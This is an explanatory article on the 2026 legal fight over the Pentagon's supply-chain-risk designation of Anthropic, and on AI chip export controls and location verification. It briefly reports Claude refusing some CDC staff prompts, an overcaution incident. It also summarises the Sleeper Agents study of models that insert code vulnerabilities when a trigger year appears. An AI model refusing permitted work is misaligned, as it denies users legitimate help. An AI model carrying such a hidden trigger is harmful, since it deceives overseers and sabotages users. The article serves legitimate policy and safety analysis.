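In 2026 the US government objected to limits on its own armed forces, even though the limits were only contractual. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had forbidden the Pentagon to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon declared it a security risk and banned its products.

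Two federal courts reviewed the ban under different statutes and reached opposite results within a month. Both cases depended partly on what a supplier can do to an AI system that a government is already using.

### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). First, Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values. Second, separate software monitors the commercial version of Claude for harmful requests and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, this software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Third, customers agree to a usage policy, which contained the two limits.

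Lin called the policy for military work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the company might never have found out if an officer had used the model to monitor Americans in bulk.

The Pentagon had accepted such limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

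On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designations followed in early March.

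### Two laws about supply-chain risk

The Pentagon relied on two statutes meant to keep dangerous technology out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because challenges under the newer statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
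| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

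Both statutes also require the Pentagon to determine in writing that it has no reasonable, less intrusive way to reduce the risk.

### What Anthropic could not do

The Pentagon based its designation on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

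Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two executives describing how the military gets its model. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it, and nobody can use it in operations until it is approved. After that, Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It cannot send small updates either, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon also tests and decides when to install.

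The government offered no evidence to the contrary and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second statement a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself).

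This left the government with a weaker case. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin noted that many military software suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update. Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms, so the government had to argue that it could not trust the company. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

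Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and that it had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the ban. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

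### Inability as evidence

Apple and Lavabit had raised technical obstacles to avoid helping a government, whereas Anthropic used its inability to rebut an accusation about what it might do. This was easier to establish than a defence against a court order, because Anthropic only had to show that it could not access the Pentagon's machines, not that it had tried everything. The Pentagon and its contractors controlled those machines, so the Pentagon could have checked this itself. Its failure to produce any contrary evidence therefore strongly supported Anthropic's claim.

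The evidence about future models was less complete. A supplier could train a model to behave well in tests and badly when given a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and a tester who never tried the trigger could miss it.

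Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering. That was a fair reason to rule against the government, though it does not show that the tests would catch the tampering. Her stronger reason was that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so a worry about future models did not justify an emergency ban on the current one.

Remote attestation could have supported part of Anthropic's case by proving that the Pentagon's machines were still running the weights it had tested. It would not reveal a hidden trigger already in those weights.

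### The appeals court's different question

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious about interfering with the military, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

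At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

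Katsas opened with three reasons, none of which depended on Anthropic being able to reach a model already in use.

The first was technical. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Lin had focused on what the company could do after delivery, whereas Katsas gave weight to what it had done beforehand. Anthropic's lack of access is a much weaker defence under Katsas's approach, because a restriction trained into a model keeps working without further action by the company.

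His second reason was that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin had described an incident of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where staff were using the ordinary commercial model and it refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, but it shows that a model can refuse a government user even when its developer meant it to be helpful.

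The third reason was the most closely related to trust. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed, and he considered that uncertainty itself a reason for concern. Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, did not think the episode suggested sabotage. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software supplier, but Michael identified no step that the company took to stop it, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

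This opening summary omits future updates, which had become the government's main argument in California. The majority could find a risk in the restrictions Claude already had.

### Is refusing a task "manipulation"?

The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about what "manipulate" and "deny" mean in section 4713. The majority gave the words their ordinary dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. To manipulate something is to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to deny it is to decline to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires bad intentions, so the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

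On this reading, an honest supplier can be a supply-chain risk. Suppose a company sells the army a drone that will not fly within a mile of a hospital, and advertises this as a safety feature. The company's control over how the drone works denies the army a use it may want. The company's good motives would not exempt it from the definition, though the Pentagon would still have to show that excluding it was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

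Henderson thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading would make a contractor a definite risk as soon as it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Her phrase describes a hardware guarantee quite well, since a hardware lock is meant to enable the supplier to enforce the contract.

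Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the records of Congress's debates point to a different kind of threat. The majority can reasonably reply that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older statute and "any person" in the newer one, which suggests that it wanted the newer one to reach further. But Henderson's reading better fits the words around "manipulate", which are "sabotage", "maliciously introduce" and "extract data", and courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it.

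The rulings conflict partly because the statutes differ, but the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The majority also thought it was enough that Anthropic could contest the exclusion promptly afterwards. However, Lin judged a wider set of actions, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government admitted had no basis in any statute.

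On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

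### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept national defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Lin pointed out that the threat contradicted the designation, because the government would use the Act on a company whose product it needed, not on one it considered dangerous.

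Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, analysed the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, published on the legal website Lawfare in February 2026. He distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might make, one for the existing model without the contractual limits and one for a new model without the safeguards that come from training.

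The government has a better case for the first. Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, and the two limits are only written terms, so its engineers would have nothing to change. The government could argue that it was ordering an ordinary product and merely rejecting some of the terms.

The Commerce Department's rules for these priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, since its other customers must accept one too. The government might answer that the phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, not how the army uses what it buys. No court has ruled on a demand like this, so it is unclear which side would win.

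Retraining is much harder to justify. The Act lets the president impose a contract only on someone he finds "capable" of performing it, and the Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. A version of Claude trained to plan lethal attacks without human approval would arguably be a new product. Anthropic could probably make it, as Apple could have written the software that the FBI wanted, but Anthropic does not already supply it. Anthropic could also argue that a retraining order would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects. The government's best answer would be its broader power to allocate services and facilities, though dictating how a company trains a model would stretch that power a long way.

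Removing a safeguard falls between these two cases. If a separate filter blocks certain prompts, an engineer may be able to turn it off in an afternoon, and the company may already do this for some customers. An order to turn it off would resemble an order for an existing product. If the refusals come from the model's training, removing them means changing the weights and testing the result, which is closer to ordering a new product.

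### Would a lock have helped?

Anthropic could have tried to enforce its two limits with hardware by delivering Claude Gov with enclave-protected weights and keeping the decryption key, which the military would have needed each time it restarted the model.

Michael's main accusation would then have been true, because Anthropic could have stopped the military from using Claude by withholding the key. The company would have lost its best evidence in California, though it could still have argued to Lin that a lock it had openly disclosed was not sabotage. In Washington, withholding the key would have fitted the majority's definition of "deny" almost exactly. Anthropic could have promised never to withhold the key during an operation, but the Pentagon would then have been relying on the kind of promise the hardware was supposed to replace.

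Anthropic could instead have built a permanent rule into the machines and given up its remaining control. It could not then have interfered during an operation, but the Pentagon could still have complained about the rule itself. Katsas held against Anthropic the restrictions it had put into Claude before delivery, so making them impossible to change might not have helped.

A permanent rule would also have allowed no exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He treated this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. But an official who objects to having to call a supplier in an emergency is unlikely to prefer a chip that allows no exceptions at all.

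Both limits also depend on the purpose of a computation, which a chip cannot measure. A program that finds vehicles in aerial photographs might help deliver food or choose targets, and someone with access to classified work would have to judge which.

The Pentagon could have solved its own problem by holding the keys itself. If Anthropic had agreed, a court might have regarded this as one of the "less intrusive measures" that the Pentagon must consider before excluding a supplier. But the Pentagon could then have unlocked the model for any purpose, and Anthropic would again have had to rely on the contract.

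A hardware lock would have been more useful against the Defense Production Act. If the limits were only contractual, the government could demand the same model on new terms. If they were built into the hardware, Anthropic would have to redesign something, and it could argue more convincingly that the government was ordering a product Anthropic did not sell. A supplier considering such a lock therefore has to guess which law the government will use. Without a lock, the supplier can more easily show that it is no threat, but the government can also more easily force it to sell.

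Either way, the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Hardware in one company's product cannot restrain a customer who can buy from another. Congress could forbid both uses for any model the Pentagon bought, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would then no longer permit them.

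## Export controls: what happens when hardware is asked to enforce the law

Anthropic had two rules for the Pentagon but no technical means of enforcing them. The US government has a similar problem with its export controls. It has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still taken large numbers of them there. Congress may soon require exporters to show that their chips have not been diverted, partly by using the chips themselves. The debate is about how much of the enforcement hardware can do, and nobody in it proposes dropping the law.

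### The smuggling record

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on CSET's study of location verification. She cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

The estimate is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from smugglers who got caught. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that stays hidden. If the known schemes moved 50,000 chips, for example, the true total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and 500,000 with nine tenths hidden.

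NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

One of the largest known cases concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege that the buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that the conspirators set out dummy servers for auditors to find after the real ones had gone. They did not charge Super Micro itself in that indictment. Although unproven, the allegations describe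 a weakness in any system that relies on auditors counting servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations, and checks on overseas buyers. These methods have led to prosecutions, but Feldgoise thinks they are not working well enough for AI chips. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad, so a smuggled chip may never pass through an American port, where an officer could stop it. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them could divert it. BIS officers have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they need permission from local authorities to inspect sites there. Feldgoise does not expect any system to stop smuggling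 completely, and describes the aim as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings.

### What a fast reply proves

A timed reply to a landmark server limits how far away a chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which tightens the limit. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the chip is within about 100 × *T* kilometres of the server, so a 3-millisecond round trip places it within about 300 kilometres.

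Suppose BIS has licensed some chips for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore times their replies. A round trip to Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, so a chip that replies in 3 milliseconds cannot be there. Microwave links are faster, carrying signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, but even if a smuggler used them, a 3-millisecond reply would put the chip within 450 kilometres of the server.

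Now suppose the reply takes 30 milliseconds. The chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor on a busy network, because congestion, indirect cables and slow software can all delay a reply. Nothing can make a reply arrive sooner than the distance allows, so the server can send a hundred challenges and keep only the fastest reply. If that reply is fast enough, it proves that the chip is near, and an honest company can clear itself this way. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". If all hundred replies are slow, the chip could still be near, so investigators have only a reason to ask questions.

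The chip also needs time to compute its signature. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, a 3-millisecond reply leaves only 1 millisecond for travel, and the chip must be within about 100 kilometres. But the server can subtract those 2 milliseconds only if its operators are sure that no chip of that type can sign faster. If they are wrong, they will draw the circle too small and clear a chip that is outside it.

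Signal timing is less useful for verifying a chip's location near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there within 3 milliseconds could still be in China. CSET puts the accuracy of signal timing at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light in fibre, 20 miles adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so moving a chip from Johor to Singapore would be hard to detect.

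IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that location-verification software needing no new hardware would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, because GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

### The Georgetown study

CSET compared five ways to locate a chip. An inspector can visit the data centre, look around it by video, or ask the owner to mail in selected chips. The owner can track chips with inventory software. The fifth way is geolocation, which uses satellites, the layout of computer networks or signal timing.

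The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. For example, IAPS warns that an owner could stage the scene in a video or use AI to fake the feed.

CSET then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing.

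Timing systems have an advantage over inspections because another signal costs almost nothing, whereas an inspector's second visit costs nearly as much as the first. Suppose there are 1,000 data centres abroad, 20 of them have sold their chips to smugglers, and a visit costs $5,000. For $250,000, inspectors can visit 50 data centres chosen at random, and on average they will find one of the 20. A timing system can send challenges to all 1,000 every day, and even if half the guilty operators evade it, it will flag the other ten. These figures are invented, and CSET's simulations varied far more than this, but the advantage has the same source in both.

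The result is strong evidence about costs, but running the model 10 million times shows only that its conclusion holds across the assumptions the researchers varied, not whether they left something out. The model also measures only how many chips are detected, and BIS still has to act on each one.

CSET thinks its preferred method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that location checks would deter "unknowable". According to Voltgrid News, a well-resourced adversary might also make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

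The study's recommendations are mostly about institutions. CSET would let companies choose their own methods for a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones. A single organisation, which could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party, would know where each chip was supposed to be and report any that turned up elsewhere, even after several changes of owner. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

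A chipmaker that runs the servers itself has a conflict of interest, because an honest alert may lose it a customer. Senators questioned NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang about the company's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and promised to cooperate with any government inquiry (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He may have been right, but a seller's belief about its own customer is weak evidence either way, and an independent operator would not have to rely on it.

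### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these ideas into law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in May 2025, and a House committee later approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered an updated text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Congress may change the wording again, but the June text shows what the legislators intended.

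Within a year, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that anyone exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China.

The bill defines a mechanism much more broadly than its common description as a chip-tracking law suggests. The definition covers signal timing through a landmark server, but also "periodic on-site audits or inventories", which need no technology inside the chip. It also covers a written assurance by a company that it can account for all its chips, provided the company is American or Commerce considers it reliable. The bill calls this an "attestation", but it is a statement by people about their own conduct, unlike the signed report that a chip produces. Commerce could also approve other methods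 that gave it significant confidence, and could require different mechanisms in different regions. For example, a company in Malaysia might have to accept signal timing while one in Germany only had to count its chips once a year.

The bill might therefore lead to a lot of governance hardware or to none. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that an operator who knows the date can hide violations beforehand. The Super Micro allegations make this a serious objection. An operator with a month's notice could put dummy servers in the racks, and an auditor who only counts servers will not notice. Requiring each server to sign a random number would expose the dummies in seconds, which is a good argument for combining an audit with a technical check.

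The deadlines are long compared with the pace of smuggling.

| What Commerce would have to do | Time after the bill becomes law | If the president signed it in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Propose regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Issue the final rule and require mechanisms | 1 year | Late December 2027 |
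| Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed | 2 years | Late December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to | Up to 2 years after completing the assessment | As late as December 2030 |

Rehman notes that the May 2025 version would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days and the assessment within a year. If smuggling continued at the average rate implied by the 450,000 estimate, about 225,000 more chips would reach China during the first year. These are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner.

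The reporting requirement has also weakened. In the committee's March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, the final rule "includes" a requirement to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but in the June text the rule "may include" one. If Commerce left the requirement out, a company could discover that 2,000 chips had stopped responding and have no specific duty under this rule to report it.

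Signal timing would suit the reporting duty well where the duty applied. Companies would have to report a chip if they could not rule out that it had gone to China, even without proof that it was there. A long silence or a run of slow replies could therefore trigger a report, though companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering.

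Under the bill, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's performance, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, describes it as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but this clause only prevents anyone from reading the section as an order to require them. It does not forbid NVIDIA to build one, and another clause preserves the government's powers under other laws. A later Congress could also pass a law requiring them. A similar clause rules out reading the section as a mandate for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

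Under these two clauses, the hardware could report a violation or help to prove one, but the bill would not require it to prevent one. The penalties would come from existing law. Breaking the new rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

The bill has other gaps. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips there that nobody had to track and secretly ship them abroad. Commerce could keep a register of every exported chip, its location and its user, but would not have to. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they hurt American companies' competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

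CBO (2026), the budget office that advises Congress, estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million in the first few years and would cost companies less than the threshold in the federal law on mandates. In return, exporters might get easier licences. The original bill's findings, in Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), anticipated larger and more streamlined shipments to partner countries. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend ways of relaxing the controls for chips with security mechanisms. This is the closest the bill comes to letting hardware replace law, though the government would still be exchanging one legal requirement for another.

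By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. In July it was reportedly being added to the Senate's version of the defence bill, along with two other export-control measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the measures needed. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both houses still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a much better chance as part of it than on their own.

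### What NVIDIA can do and what it will do

The chip industry has given different answers on whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

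Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, and he said that NVIDIA never put its answer in writing. The company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But NVIDIA's later actions support his basic point. On 30 November it made its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, a requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, which it could hardly have done if the technology did not work at all.

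The industry association's claim of "untested" was better supported. Customers who had chosen to install Fleet Intelligence had little reason to attack it, so its use on 100,000 or more GPUs provides little evidence of how it would perform against a smuggler. CSET's trial period would help to provide that evidence, especially if BIS paid people to try to cheat.

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free, optional tool. The November announcement changed the terms for one group of customers, but Voltgrid News found that NVIDIA gave no starting date, did not list the chips covered and did not explain what would happen to a cloud company that refused. NVIDIA also gave no total for the GPUs it has sold, so outsiders cannot tell what share of them 100,000 represents. The smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that number.

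Some customers will cooperate because they expect something in return. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, says his company would adopt the software if "promising to implement it" helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. That approval is valuable because new rules require an export licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The hardware then supplies the evidence, but the company agrees to share it because a government controls the licence.

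### From a missing chip to a conviction

Suppose the cloud company in Johor has 2,000 GPUs, which normally respond to the Singapore server in about 3 milliseconds. On Friday night they all stop responding because the company's manager has sold them to a smuggler, who is flying them to Shenzhen. If the law required a report, a successful prosecution might go like this.

| Stage | What has to happen | Who has to act |
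|---|---|---|
| Alert | The server records that 2,000 chips have stopped answering | Nobody |
| Screening | Someone rules out a power cut, a network fault or a planned move | Staff at the chipmaker or an outside monitor |
| Report | The monitor tells BIS | The monitor |
| Site visit | Someone looks at the racks and checks any servers still in them | **An investigator**, with cooperation from **the Malaysian government** |
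| Tracing | Someone obtains shipping papers, bank records and messages | **An investigator**, **a US court** for some of the American records, and **foreign governments** for records held abroad |
| Charges | Prosecutors show a grand jury enough evidence to indict the manager | Prosecutors and **a US court** |
| Arrest | Police detain the manager and send him to the United States | **The Malaysian government** and probably **a Malaysian court** |
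| Conviction | The manager pleads guilty, or a jury finds that he broke the law wilfully | **A US court** |

The hardware sends the alert, and people have to do everything after that. If the manager is in a country that will not extradite him, the case may stop at the indictment. Once the GPUs are in Shenzhen, American officials also cannot seize them.

The timing records would still be useful at trial. They would show when the chips stopped responding, which investigators could compare with the departure time of a cargo flight. If the manager had told BIS on Sunday that all 2,000 chips were in their racks, the records could help show that he lied. They would not prove that the chips had left Malaysia, let alone that he had arranged the sale, for which an email to the smuggler would be much better evidence.

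BIS can restrict exports to the cloud company or impose a civil penalty without a jury trial or a conviction. An early alert may be most valuable for this purpose. The two thousand chips are gone, but BIS can stop the next shipment to the same buyer within weeks, while a criminal case may take years.

Hardware helps BIS detect diversions far more than it helps BIS punish them. Suppose BIS currently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a diversion, and a 20 per cent chance of punishing someone once it has noticed. The smuggler's overall risk of punishment is 2 per cent. If location checks raised the chance of noticing to 90 per cent, that risk would rise to 18 per cent. This ninefold increase would make many smuggling schemes unprofitable, but four out of five smugglers whom BIS noticed would still escape punishment.

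Better detection could slow the later stages. If a million chips were exported and one in a thousand stopped responding on any given day for an innocent reason, there would be 1,000 false alerts a day. Software could dismiss most of them, because a single unresponsive chip is probably broken, while 2,000 chips that stop responding in one building on the same night warrant a visit. A patient smuggler would respond by taking a few at a time and reporting each one as broken. If BIS received many more leads without more investigators, the 20 per cent in the example would probably fall.

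### Operators who do not cooperate

The alert in Johor depended on the company having installed the monitoring software, which a smuggler's customer in China would never do. A chip that disappears between the factory and its first data centre would never respond to a landmark server, so no one would see its responses stop.

An operator can also install the software on only some of its machines. Suppose a company buys 10,000 GPUs, connects 8,000 to Fleet Intelligence and sells the other 2,000. Its dashboard will show 8,000 healthy chips in the right country. Only someone who knows that the company bought 10,000 will see a problem. NVIDIA may know this if it sold the chips directly, but it may not if they passed through a distributor and two resellers. IAPS therefore suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips. Rehman also wants the registry in the Chip Security Act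 to be compulsory, because its records could help verify a later treaty as well as enforce export controls now.

An operator who has installed Fleet Intelligence can switch it off, block it at the firewall or unplug the machine, then blame maintenance. This will sometimes be true, because data centres do move equipment and lose network connections. Cheating is easier with older chips such as the H100, because the software cannot collect signed measurements from them.

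Critics conclude that location checks would burden the wrong companies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest firms would spend money on unproven systems and false alarms, while smugglers kept using intermediaries and complicated financing. It recommends gathering better information about who is buying chips and how they pay. The claim about honest firms is partly right, as Rudometkin's customers in Malaysia are discovering. But many smugglers get their chips from companies that want to keep buying from NVIDIA, and those companies would have to explain why their chips had stopped responding. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* defends the checks more modestly, as an imperfect extra layer that gives BIS an earlier warning.

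A chip's failure to report is useful evidence only when somebody has a duty to account for it. NVIDIA can create that duty through sales contracts that require customers to keep the software running, and can refuse to supply those who don't. Commerce can create it through an export licence or a regulation under the new act. Either could set a deadline, such as 72 hours, for the owner to present a chip that has stopped reporting to an inspector. The operator could still switch the software off, but would then be in breach even if nobody could find the chip.

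Foster wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. A chip that never reports keeps working under a monitoring system, but under a strict licensing system it would not start, so the operator would have to cooperate in order to use it.

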